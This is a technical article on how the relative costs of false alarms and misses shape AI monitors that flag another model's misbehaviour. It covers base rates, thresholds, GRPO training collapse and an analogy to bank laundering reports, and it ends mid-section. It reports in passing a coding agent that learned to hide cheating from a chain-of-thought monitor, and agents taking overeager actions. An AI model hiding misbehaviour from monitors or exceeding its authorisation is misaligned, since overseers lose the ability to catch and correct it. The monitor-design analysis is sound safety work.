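# How the costs of false alarms and misses shape AI monitors

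## What a flag tells its reader

An AI monitor is an AI system that reads the outputs, actions or reasoning of another model, called the watched model, and decides whether to report misbehaviour. Such a report is called a flag. Companies run monitors because language models increasingly work as agents that edit code, run commands, send mail and make payments, and these agents produce far more activity than staff could read.

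A monitor can raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless case, or miss a harmful case by leaving it unflagged. Someone has to decide how bad each error is, whether with a number in a training run or a sentence in a prompt. That decision largely determines how often the monitor flags cases, and therefore how much readers should believe its flags.

### What a monitor reads and returns

Many monitors are general-purpose language models with special instructions. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models as monitors in a fairly typical setup. The monitor received a task and the watched model's answer, sometimes with the reasoning behind it. Under one prompt, it returned only true or false. Under another, it also had to name the kind of misbehaviour, grade its severity and quote the passages that showed it. Other monitors return a score, and the operator chooses the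 level at which a score becomes a flag.

Designers disagree about how much a monitor should see. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a monitor that saw the watched model's chain of thought (the working it writes out before it acts) along with its actions and final outputs caught far more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only the actions. By contrast, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that sees the user's messages and the coding agent's commands but none of the agent's own prose, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision.

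The value of a flag also depends on who or what acts on it. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studies a setting in which a flag sends the record of a finished session to a human analyst. Any harm has already happened by then, and a false alarm wastes the analyst's time. In Claude Code, a flag blocks a command before it runs. The agent receives the refusal with a reason and usually finds another route, so a false alarm typically leads to one retry. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system asks the user. A flag can also feed a training process, where it lowers the watched model's reward. A false alarm then penalises good behaviour, quite possibly without anyone noticing.

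### Four outcomes and a base rate

Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 cases a day and 2% of them are harmful. It flags 90% of the harmful cases and 10% of the harmless ones. These round numbers will serve as the running example from here on. They produce the following day's work:

| | Harmful cases | Harmless cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 (hits) | 9,800 (false alarms) | 11,600 |
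| Not flagged | 200 (misses) | 88,200 (correct passes) | 88,400 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The hit rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, which in the table is 1,800 of 2,000, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, 9,800 of 98,000, or 10%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, 2%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 1,800 of 11,600, or 15.5%.

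So a monitor that is right about nine harmful cases in ten, and about nine harmless cases in ten, is wrong in more than five of every six flags it raises. The harmless cases outnumber the harmful ones 49 to 1, and a tenth of a very large group is still a large group. Bayes' rule gives the general relation. With *b* for the base rate, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false alarm rate:

precision = (*b* × *h*) / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

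The absence of a flag is also informative. Of the 88,400 unflagged cases, 200 are harmful, so the probability of harm falls from 2% before the monitor looked to 0.23%. The risk in any single unflagged case is low, but 200 harmful cases still get through every day.

When harm is rare, lowering the false alarm rate improves precision much more than catching more of the harmful cases. If the monitor caught every harmful case and kept its false alarm rate of 10%, precision would rise only from 15.5% to 16.9%. If it instead kept its hit rate and cut the false alarm rate to 1%, precision would reach 64.7%.

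The base rate matters just as much, and the monitor cannot change it. With the same hit and false alarm rates, precision would be 90% if half of all cases were harmful, 44% if 8% were, and under 1% if one in a thousand were. Published precision figures can therefore mislead. Yang and colleagues paired every harmful case in their test with a harmless one, which is a sensible way to measure the two error rates, but half of an agent's real work is unlikely to be misbehaviour. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or otherwise anomalous agents. In the test sets that included both anomalous and normal cases, between 16% and 86% of cases were anomalous. They then calculated that, if 2% of sessions were attacks, fewer than one in ten flags would be correct for a released monitor that flags 90% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of harmless ones.

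Hit rates and false alarm rates carry over better from test to deployment, but only if the harmless cases in the test resemble those in real use. At a 2% attack rate, one detector trained by Abbasi and colleagues had a precision of 11.7% against ordinary harmless sessions and 3.9% against deliberately difficult ones. A false alarm rate is an average over many kinds of harmless behaviour, so it changes when the mix of behaviour changes.

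### Axelsson's argument

Computer security faced this problem long before AI monitors existed. Intrusion detection systems search a network's records for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson asked how good such a system would have to be for its alarms to deserve attention. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, a patient who tests positive on a 99% accurate test has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

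Axelsson imagined a small installation with a few dozen users and a single security officer who has other duties. Its machines write a million log records a day. He estimated that an intrusion spans about ten records, so he treated the log as 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions. A detector with a perfect hit rate and a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 would raise about one false alarm a day alongside two correct ones, for a precision of 66%. If the false alarm rate rose to one in 1,000, which would still look excellent in most tests, the officer would get 100 false alarms a day along with the two correct ones, and precision would fall to about 2%.

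The hit rate has little effect on precision. At the stricter false alarm rate, a detector that catches 70% of intrusions still has a precision of 58%. Axelsson concluded that what such a system can do depends more on how well it suppresses false alarms than on how well it recognises intrusions. He reviewed published results for a number of detectors, and several had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high for his installation.

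Axelsson also expected an officer who sees mostly false alarms to learn to ignore all alarms, even on days with enough time to check every one. He had weaker evidence for this part of his argument. He knew of no experiments on intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships, which suggested to him that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its signals are false. He was also open about having assumed the two intrusions a day. The calculation works for any base rate, but how worrying the result is depends on the rate assumed.

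The running example is a mild case by that standard. It has 100,000 cases a day, as Axelsson's does, but 2,000 of them are harmful, compared with two in his. At his base rate, the same monitor would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day and catch only one or two harmful cases.

### When a flag is informative

A flag can be wrong most of the time and still be useful. In the running example, about one in every six or seven flagged cases involves misbehaviour, compared with one in fifty cases overall. A flag is informative if its presence or absence changes the probability that a case is harmful.

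A monitor that flags all 100,000 cases has a hit rate of 100%, but its precision is 2%, the same as the base rate. Its reader learns nothing from a flag, because the monitor flags every case. A reader also learns nothing from a monitor that flags no cases, since each case still has a 2% chance of being harmful. Yet this second monitor gives the right verdict on 98% of cases, against 90% for the monitor in the running example, which is a good reason to distrust plain accuracy as a measure when harm is rare.

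These two monitors are the extremes of a range. A monitor between them that flagged 30% of cases at random would have a hit rate of 30%, a false alarm rate of 30% and, once again, a precision of 2%. Flags carry information only when the two rates differ. Axelsson made the same observation with a graph of hit rate against false alarm rate. Detectors that guess at random fall on the diagonal between the corner where the detector flags nothing and the corner where it flags everything, and any sensible detector has to lie above that diagonal.

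The measure of how much they carry is the likelihood ratio. For a flag, it is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, or how many times more often the monitor flags a harmful case than a harmless one. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2019), in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, set out the rule for using it in medical testing, and the rule carries over unchanged:

odds of harm after the flag = odds of harm before the flag × likelihood ratio

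In the running example, the odds before any flag are 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio for a flag is 90% divided by 10%, or 9, so a flag raises the odds to 9 to 49, the same 15.5% probability as before. For an unflagged case, the ratio is the miss rate divided by the share of harmless cases that pass, 10% over 90%, or one ninth. This lowers the odds to 1 to 441, a probability of 0.23%. For the monitor that flags everything, the ratio for a flag is 100% over 100%, or 1, so a flag leaves the odds unchanged.

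A high hit rate does not guarantee a high likelihood ratio. The blood sugar test that Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh use as their example detects only 60% of diabetics, compared with 90% for the monitor in the running example, but its false alarm rate is only 5%, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 12. A negative result from that test, however, is much less reassuring than no flag from the monitor. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that check citations, shows a similar pattern. At a 2% base rate, models that detected at least 89% of the bad citations had a precision below 3%, and a more cautious model that detected fewer had higher precision.

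This definition of "informative" is weak, and some researchers use a stricter one. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict misbehaviour before it happens, requires an "informative monitor" to have a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70% at an 8% base rate. Together these imply a likelihood ratio of about 27, three times that of the running example. The stricter definition suits someone choosing a product, but the weaker one is more useful for studying how payoffs can ruin a monitor, because the worst outcome is a likelihood ratio of exactly one. This is called a flag-everything collapse when the monitor reaches that ratio by flagging every case.

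### Where the payoffs enter

Payoffs can act on a monitor during training, at deployment, or after an audit, and the mechanism differs each time.

A developer who trains a monitor by reinforcement learning runs it on cases with known answers and scores each outcome, with perhaps one point for a hit, zero for a correct pass, minus one for a false alarm and minus five for a miss. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal weights to make the kinds of verdict that scored well more likely. The model doesn't need to see these scores or want points. Saying that a trained monitor "responds to payoffs" means only that training pushes it towards the pattern of flagging that scores highest on the training cases, though training may stop well short of that pattern. The weights are fixed once training ends, so a developer who later decides that misses deserve a penalty of ten has to train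 the monitor again.

Training also follows the reward the developer wrote, which may not be the one they meant. OpenAI penalised a coding agent whenever a monitor flagged its reasoning, hoping to stop it from cheating. The flags went away, but the agent cheated only somewhat less, and the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. Hiding was easier because the monitor could read only the agent's reasoning. The experiment trained the watched model rather than the monitor, but reinforcement learning works the same way on a monitor, and a monitor's rewards can be just as badly specified.

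Once a monitor is deployed, its weights are fixed, and the operator responds to the costs of error. If the monitor returns scores, the operator can lower the threshold to get more hits, but this also brings more false alarms. If it returns verdicts, the operator can rewrite the prompt. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code runs in two stages whose prompts differ only in the final instruction. The fast stage is told to answer at once and "err on the side of blocking", and the slower stage to reason carefully about whatever the fast stage blocked. The fast stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones, meaning actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With both stages, the monitor blocked 0.4% and missed 17%. The wording doesn't fully explain this difference, because the slower stage can also reason before it answers, and a second check that can only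 overturn blocks is bound to reduce false alarms and increase misses.

Prompts adjust a monitor less precisely than thresholds do. Yang and colleagues' longer prompt told the monitor to be conservative and to report no misbehaviour if the evidence was insufficient, but false alarms on plain safety violations still rose sharply. Yang and colleagues suspect that the prompt's demand for quotations encouraged the models to read too much into whatever was easy to quote.

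An audit is a more expensive and more reliable check of a case, by a person or a stronger system. A human inspector can lose a bonus or a job if an audit finds mistakes. A monitor has neither to lose, so an audit affects its later verdicts only if people respond by retraining it, rewriting its instructions, giving it better information or replacing it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one example. Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, planted synthetic attacks in real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those the monitor had missed. Anthropic changed the monitor, mainly by giving it more context about the environment it was protecting, and Apollo tested it again, this time including attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Those figures don't include false alarms, which matter here because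 a monitor can always reduce its misses by flagging more cases.

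## How the price of each error sets the flagging threshold

A monitor can rarely prove that a case is harmful. At best it can estimate the probability of harm, and the penalties for false alarms and misses determine how high that probability must be to justify a flag.

### The threshold rule

Suppose correct verdicts cost nothing, a false alarm costs *F* and a miss costs *M*. A case is harmful with probability *p*. Flagging it is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of a flag is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. The flag is cheaper when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

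flag when *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Elkan (2001) gave the standard account of this rule for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and pointed out that the threshold depends only on the cost ratio, the penalty for a miss divided by the penalty for a false alarm. Multiplying both penalties by ten therefore leaves the threshold unchanged. If the ratio is *r*, the threshold is 1 / (1 + *r*), which is 50% for equal penalties, 4.8% for a ratio of 20, and 1% for a ratio of 99. The threshold is below 50% whenever a miss has the larger penalty, so a monitor can be right to flag a case that is probably harmless.

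Training runs often award points for correct verdicts too. The cost ratio then depends on the difference in points between a right and a wrong verdict on each kind of case. In the scheme mentioned earlier, a hit earns six points more than a miss and a correct pass earns one point more than a false alarm, so the cost ratio is 6, even though the penalties alone, five and one, would give 5. Elkan also described a case where the rule fails. If a false alarm scores higher than a correct pass, and a hit still scores higher than a miss, the best policy is to flag everything regardless of the evidence. A large bonus for explaining each flag could accidentally have this effect.

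### Which cost ratios keep flags informative

In the running example, suppose the monitor can detect only whether a case looks suspicious. Nine in ten harmful cases look suspicious, as do one in ten harmless ones. As before, the odds of harm are 9 to 49 for a suspicious case and 1 to 441 for any other.

In terms of odds, the rule is to flag when the odds of harm exceed 1 to *r*. Suspicious cases pass that test once the cost ratio is above 49/9, or about 5.4. The remaining cases pass it once the ratio is above 441. Between those two values, the monitor does best by flagging what looks suspicious. Below 5.4 it does best by flagging nothing, and above 441 by flagging everything. The daily totals confirm this, with a false alarm costing one unit:

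| Cost ratio | Flag nothing | Flag suspicious cases | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 10,800 | 98,000 |
| 20 | 40,000 | 13,800 | 98,000 |
| 500 | 1,000,000 | 109,800 | 98,000 |

At a ratio of 5, the 1,800 hits save 9,000 units, less than the 9,800 units that the accompanying false alarms cost. At a ratio of 500, the 200 remaining misses cost 100,000 units, more than the 88,200 units that the extra false alarms needed to catch them would cost. The monitor is equally good at telling cases apart in all three rows.

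For any base rate *b*, hit rate *h* and false alarm rate *f*, the limits are:

lowest informative ratio = ((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (*f* / *h*)

highest informative ratio = ((1 − *b*) / *b*) × ((1 − *f*) / (1 − *h*))

The highest ratio is always 81 times the lowest for this monitor, because the base rate cancels when one is divided by the other. A monitor that is better at telling harmful cases from harmless ones has a wider range, and rarer harm moves the whole range upwards. At Axelsson's base rate of two in 100,000, the range runs from about 5,600 to 450,000, so this monitor should never flag anything if a miss is less than about 5,600 times as bad as a false alarm.

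Most monitors use graded evidence, so their behaviour changes more gradually as the ratio changes, but they can still reach the extreme of giving every case the same label. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026) models a classifier with graded evidence and finds that, past a certain level of imbalance, it assigns even the most incriminating case to the majority class. The rule also assumes the evidence is fixed, and heavier penalties can have other effects when reading a case carefully takes effort.

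### Training sets with too much harm in them

Developers usually train monitors on a much higher proportion of misbehaviour than occurs in use, since a training set with 2% harmful cases would contain few examples of harm. If half of the training cases are harmful, the odds of harm before any evidence become even, so a suspicious case has odds of 9 to 1 and any other case has odds of 1 to 9. The informative range becomes 1/9 to 9.

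A cost ratio of 20 is well inside the range for deployment, and a developer could reasonably choose it after weighing misses against false alarms. But it is far outside the range for the balanced training set. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless cases, flagging only the suspicious ones costs 210, with 10 from false alarms and 200 from misses, while flagging everything costs 100. Training on these rewards therefore makes the monitor collapse into flagging everything, even though the developer estimated the costs correctly.

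The correction is to multiply the intended ratio by the odds of harm in use and divide it by the odds of harm in training:

training ratio = intended ratio × (odds in use / odds in training)

Here the training penalty for a miss, relative to a false alarm, is 20 × 1/49, or about 0.41. So on balanced data, even a developer who thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm should penalise false alarms almost two and a half times as heavily as misses, because each harmless case in the training set stands for 49 times as much real traffic as each harmful one.

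The same adjustment can be made by changing the training data. Elkan proved a formula for how many harmless examples a training set needs if the learning method treats both errors alike. For a threshold of 1/21, the formula keeps one in twenty of the original harmless cases. In the running example, a day's traffic would become 2,000 harmful cases and 4,900 harmless ones, or 2.45 harmless cases for every harmful one, and training would penalize both errors equally. *RSafe* (2025) trained a safety filter by reinforcement learning with equal rewards, giving full reward for a correct prediction and none for a wrong one. When rewards are equal, whoever chooses the mix of harmful and harmless training examples also sets the threshold.

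A third option is to convert the monitor's probabilities after training. If a monitor trained on balanced data gives a case a 90% chance of being harmful, the odds are 9 to 1. Multiplying by 1/49 gives odds of 9 to 49, or a probability of 15.5%. Elkan's proof of this conversion assumes that harmful and harmless cases each look the same in training as in use, and only their proportions change. That is a strong assumption for AI agents. Abbasi and colleagues' detector had different false alarm rates on ordinary and difficult harmless sessions, and adjusting for the base rate would not have removed that difference.

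A lopsided training set can quickly bias a judge towards one verdict. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to decide whether solutions to maths problems were right. About 75% of the training solutions were wrong, and the model earned the same reward for a correct verdict whether the solution was right or wrong. It soon drifted towards calling every solution wrong. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions fixed the problem.

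The threshold rule suggests why this happened at such a modest imbalance. Odds of three to one with equal penalties affect a monitor the same way as a cost ratio of 3 on balanced data. That is within the limit of 9 for the monitor in the running example, but above the limit of 1.5 for a weaker monitor with a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 40%. A model that is still learning to tell cases apart can tolerate only a narrow range of cost ratios, so it may collapse early in training under rewards that would have suited it later.

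There is also some evidence for applying the costs after training instead of during it. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on chest X-rays with errors on pneumonia weighted 99 to 1. They compared these with classifiers trained without weights, whose probabilities they adjusted afterwards for the same costs. The adjusted classifiers had a weighted loss 7% lower on average over five runs. They argue that heavy weights push nearly all predictions towards pneumonia, so better evidence changes the predictions very little and training gains less from finding it. The effect on final diagnoses was smaller, at about 6% for pneumonia and zero for two of the other conditions. Without the later adjustment, unweighted training did worse than weighted training, so the costs still have to be applied at some stage. Elkan recommended the same approach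 in 2001, based on much simpler learning methods.

### How GRPO erases the cost ratio

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model produces a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm scores each one. It then subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result is the answer's "advantage", which determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely.

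For a monitor, the prompt is a single case. If the case is harmful, every verdict in the group is a hit or a miss, and if it is harmless, every verdict is a correct pass or a false alarm. So a group never contains both kinds of error. It has at most two rewards, *H* for the right verdict and *L* for the wrong one. Suppose *k* of the *G* verdicts are right. After subtracting the average, the rewards are:

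right verdict: ((*G* − *k*) / *G*) × (*H* − *L*)

wrong verdict: −(*k* / *G*) × (*H* − *L*)

The standard deviation is (√(*k*(*G* − *k*)) / *G*) × (*H* − *L*). Dividing by it leaves:

right verdict: √((*G* − *k*) / *k*)

wrong verdict: −√(*k* / (*G* − *k*))

The gap *H* − *L* cancels out, so if six of eight verdicts on a harmful case are hits, each hit has an advantage of 0.58 and each miss has an advantage of −1.73, whether the penalty for a miss is one point or a thousand. *AdsWorldEngine* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation for a Microsoft system that decides when a chatbot should show an advertisement.

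The algebra also shows that, among cases that look alike to the monitor, each harmful case pushes it towards flagging as strongly as each harmless case pushes it away. Training therefore replaces the intended threshold with the one for a cost ratio of 1, moving the monitor towards flagging these cases only if more than half are harmful.

The effect of this scaling depends on the training data. On realistic data with 2% harmful cases, a ratio of 1 is below the limit of 5.4, so the monitor learns to flag nothing, however severe the penalty for a miss. On balanced data, 1 is in the middle of the range and the flags stay informative. There, the scaling even protects a developer who forgot to correct a ratio of 20, but it also overrides the corrected ratio of 0.41 set by a developer who remembered. Both developers get a monitor whose threshold corresponds to a cost ratio of 49 in use, which neither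 of them chose.

The cancellation is complete only when a group has exactly two different reward values. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, studied a case with three: one point for a correct answer, nothing for declining to answer, and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 4.5, a model should answer only when it is at least 82% likely to be right. But if answers are so rare that a group contains at most one, under GRPO every penalty has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the threshold falls to 50%. When several answers appear in each group, the size of the penalty still has some influence. They confirmed this by exact calculation for penalties from 1 to 9, and in tests with a small trainable component added to a language model, where the penalty had no effect once answers were rare.

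Zuo and colleagues avoided the problem by subtracting the average and leaving out the division. Their scheme gave one point for a correct decision, minus one for a missed opportunity and minus two for an unwanted advertisement. The resulting model had the same hit rate as a prompted GPT-5 and a 39% lower false alarm rate. An earlier version, trained only on labelled examples, had cut false alarms by 75% but lost 17% of the hits. These results show that a reward that penalizes false alarms more than misses can work in a real product. However, Zuo and colleagues report no run with the division left in, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from removing it.

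### Why a collapsed monitor tends to stay collapsed

If every verdict in a group is the same, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this happens even when all the answers are wrong. If a monitor flags everything, all its verdicts on a harmless case are false alarms, and they give GRPO no training signal. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation doesn't help, because subtracting the average already makes the advantages zero.

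A monitor that has collapsed into flagging nearly everything can escape only if it occasionally passes a case. If it does so once in a thousand attempts, about 1.6% of groups of 16 will contain a pass. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates that under GRPO a lone correct answer among 16 gets an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. But a lone pass on a harmful case gets −3.87, so the larger advantage helps only if passes fall on harmless cases more often than the mix of training data alone would produce, or if that mix already favours passing.

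Che and colleagues observed a similar collapse in language models, though into silence rather than constant flagging. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of easy and hard questions, where answering everything lost points on average. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering across 500 easy test questions fell from nearly 100% to below 1% in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right at least 94% of the time. When the experiment was repeated without rewards on the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. So losing points on hard questions had made the model less likely to answer questions in general before it learned to tell the two kinds apart.

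This happened without dividing rewards by their standard deviation, a step Yang, Guo and colleagues had also removed before their maths checker collapsed. Unscaled rewards preserve the intended cost ratio, but they don't prevent a collapse when that ratio is wrong for the data or when a crude policy is easier to learn than a careful one. A common safeguard, a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, also failed in Che and colleagues' experiments because its effect faded along with the reward signal. They prove that replacing uniform groups with newly sampled ones doesn't help either, since the expected change per sampled answer stays the same. A larger model did recover in its single training run, but only after about 6,000 steps.

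The usual training chart can make this look like progress, because the model's average reward rose from below zero towards zero as it stopped answering. A developer training a monitor would do better to plot the hit rate and false alarm rate separately and look for the point where they meet.

### Prices that survive training

The simplest fix is to subtract the group's average reward without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Each group's contribution to the update is then proportional to *H* − *L*, so a miss penalized 20 times as heavily as a false alarm gets 20 times the weight. Dividing every reward by the same number, such as the standard deviation across a large batch of different cases, would also preserve this ratio.

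Reweighting the data works even with GRPO's usual scaling, because the scaling changes the rewards within each group but not the number of groups. A training set with 2.45 harmless cases for each harmful one would therefore give the intended threshold in the running example. But the developer has to build a new training set, or at least assign new weights, whenever the costs change.

A monitor could also be allowed to abstain and refer a case to someone else. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a miss 20 and an abstention 0.5. Abstaining then has the lowest expected cost when the probability of harm is between 2.5% and 50%. Below that range it is better to let the case through, and above it, to flag it. In the running example, the monitor would let the ordinary cases through and abstain on all the suspicious ones, whose probability of harm is 15.5%. These are the same 11,600 cases it would otherwise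 flag, so only their label changes. Abstention becomes useful when the monitor has stronger evidence on some cases, so that it can flag those and refer the doubtful ones.

Most experiments with abstention concern models that answer questions. *TruthRL* (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Groups of responses that contained only wrong answers and abstentions pushed the model towards abstaining, while groups with at least one correct answer pushed it away from abstaining. *KARL* (2026) found that fixed rewards like these can cause an "abstention collapse", because the groups without a correct answer dominate what the model learns about abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), however, found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Che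 and colleagues suggest that TruthRL's success is compatible with their own results, partly because its penalty for a wrong answer was already 1, so GRPO's scaling did not change it.

### Paying for probabilities

All of these repairs set a threshold during training. A developer can avoid that by training the monitor to output a probability of harm and rewarding it with a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest reward on average when the output matches the monitor's actual estimate.

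The best-known example is the Brier score. If the monitor reports *q*, the penalty is (1 − *q*)² for a harmful case and *q*² for a harmless one. For a case that is harmful with probability *p*, the expected penalty is:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the penalty is smallest when *q* equals *p*. For a suspicious case in the running example, the average penalty is 0.131 for reporting 15.5%, 0.155 for reporting zero, 0.25 for reporting 50%, and 0.845 for reporting certain harm.

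Readers of the report can then apply the threshold rule with their own costs. A team with a cost ratio of 20 would investigate anything above 4.8%, and one with a ratio of 3 would start at 25%. Neither has to retrain the monitor when its costs change. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) recommends proper scoring rules for a similar reason. These rules measure forecast quality across many thresholds and base rates.

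A proper scoring rule doesn't remove the base rate problem. A monitor trained on balanced data will learn to report 90% for a suspicious case, and the reader still has to convert that to 15.5% if the real base rate is 2%. Balanced data may be worth using anyway, because it rewards the monitor much more for learning to use the evidence. At a 2% base rate, a monitor that always reports 2% has an average penalty of 0.0196, and one that uses the evidence perfectly has 0.0172, only 12% lower. On balanced data, the corresponding penalties are 0.25 and 0.09.

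GRPO's scaling interferes with these rewards too. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of uncertain events, using a proper scoring rule based on the logarithm of the reported probability. In a synthetic test, GRPO pushed every prediction to the lowest or highest value available, 1% or 99%. They traced this to GRPO dividing rewards by their spread within each group. Once most of a group's predictions lean towards one outcome, the rewards are more spread out when the other outcome occurs, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence.

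They repeated the test with a four-billion-parameter language model that predicted the results of gene-editing experiments. With standard GRPO, its stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 29 percentage points on average. Without the division, the difference was under 4 points. Accuracy at a 50% threshold barely changed, from 67% to 68%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The distortion would matter much more for a monitor with a threshold of 4.8%, which would stop flagging suspicious cases if training pushed its estimate for them from 15.5% to 1%. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting models, also leaves out the division and proves that the distortion can flatten or shift probabilities as well as exaggerate them.

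### Training models to state their confidence

In most recent work, the model gives an answer and the probability that the answer is right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier penalty on the stated confidence. A correct answer with full confidence scores 1, a wrong answer with no confidence scores 0, and a wrong answer with full confidence scores −1. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this reward and also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

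The point for correctness is necessary because the Brier penalty alone has a loophole. A model that expects to get a hard question wrong can reduce its penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence. Che and colleagues show that the loophole closes if correctness counts for more than the Brier term. A monitor that gives a verdict and then rates its confidence in that verdict has the same loophole, but one that reports the probability of harm doesn't, because nothing it writes can change whether the case was harmful.

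Che and colleagues tested such a reward on the mixture of questions that had led their models to stop answering. They made the model answer every question in training and applied a confidence threshold only afterwards. The share of questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%, its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and its Brier penalty fell from 0.27 to 0.22. In a single run, a seven-billion-parameter model was confident enough to answer 98% of questions, with 94% accuracy and a penalty of 0.05. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state with a small trained component, so the results don't show that a model would state equally good probabilities in words. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) examined a wider family of these rewards and found "confidence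 reward hacking" on practical datasets.

A developer can train a monitor without reinforcement learning if the training cases have known labels and the monitor returns only a probability. The developer adjusts the monitor's weights to reduce the Brier penalty directly. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) shows that this leads to the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a matching reward, without the noise of sampling verdicts. It also removes the need to compare groups of verdicts and divide by their standard deviation.

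## Why heavier penalties for misses can make reports worthless

The threshold rule assumes that the monitor is penalized for both false alarms and misses. Banks that look for money laundering are monitors that face penalties for misses but almost none for false alarms. US law requires them to report suspicious transactions, and the government fines them for laundering they failed to report but not for reporting an honest customer. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models this arrangement. In the model, a large enough fine leads a bank to report everything, which gives investigators no more information than reporting nothing. Several countries have fined banks this way long enough to produce some data.

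### The bank, the government and the fine

The model follows a single transaction that has a small probability of being money laundering. A bank can read the transaction at a cost *m*. It then sees a high or low signal, which is equally accurate for laundering and for honest transfers. The monitor in the running example is such a signal, with 90% accuracy on both. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which costs *c*. The report carries one bit of information, because the bank cannot convey how suspicious the transaction was or why.

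The government decides how hard to investigate based only on whether the bank filed a report. Investigating harder costs more but makes the government more likely to learn the truth. If it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank *F*. (*F* now stands for this fine, not the penalty for a false alarm.) The bank gains nothing from a successful prosecution, so the fine is its only reason to check for laundering.

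The bank's decision depends on the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance that the government discovers unreported laundering. A $1 million fine with a 1% chance of discovery has the same effect on the bank as a $10,000 fine with certain discovery.

### A lower and an upper limit

The government wants honest reporting, meaning that the bank reads every transaction and reports only the suspicious ones. The bank will do this only if it costs less than every other option.

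The bank could instead read nothing and report nothing. In the running example, honest reporting protects it from the fine on the 1.8% of transactions that are laundering and look suspicious. In return, the bank pays *m* for every transaction and *c* for the 11.6% that it reports. Honest reporting is at least as cheap when:

0.018 × expected fine ≥ *m* + 0.116*c*

If reading a transaction costs half as much as filing a report (*m* = 0.5*c*), the expected fine must be at least 0.616*c* / 0.018, or about 34*c*.

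The bank could also read everything and report everything. It would then file reports on the other 88.4% of transactions too, and avoid the fine on the 0.2% that are laundering but look ordinary. Honest reporting is at least as cheap when:

0.002 × expected fine ≤ 0.884*c*

The expected fine can therefore be at most 442*c*. The cost of reading doesn't affect this limit, because the bank reads every transaction either way.

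With *b*, *h* and *f* as before for the base rate, hit rate and false alarm rate, and *s* for the share of all transactions that look suspicious, the general limits are:

lowest expected fine = (*m* + *s* × *c*) / (*b* × *h*)

highest expected fine = ((1 − *s*) × *c*) / (*b* × (1 − *h*))

The upper limit of 442 is one higher than the cost ratio above which the threshold rule recommends flagging everything, 441, because the bank pays for correct reports as well as false alarms. The lower limit is much further from its counterpart of 5.4, mostly because reading is costly. If reading were free, the lower limit would be 6.4*c*.

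### Why prosecutions rise and then fall

Takáts assumes that the cost of an investigation rises with the square of the effort, so the government's optimal effort is proportional to the probability of laundering. Suppose the government would uncover 5% of laundering without any information from the bank. It would then find 100 of the 2,000 harmful transactions a day in the running example.

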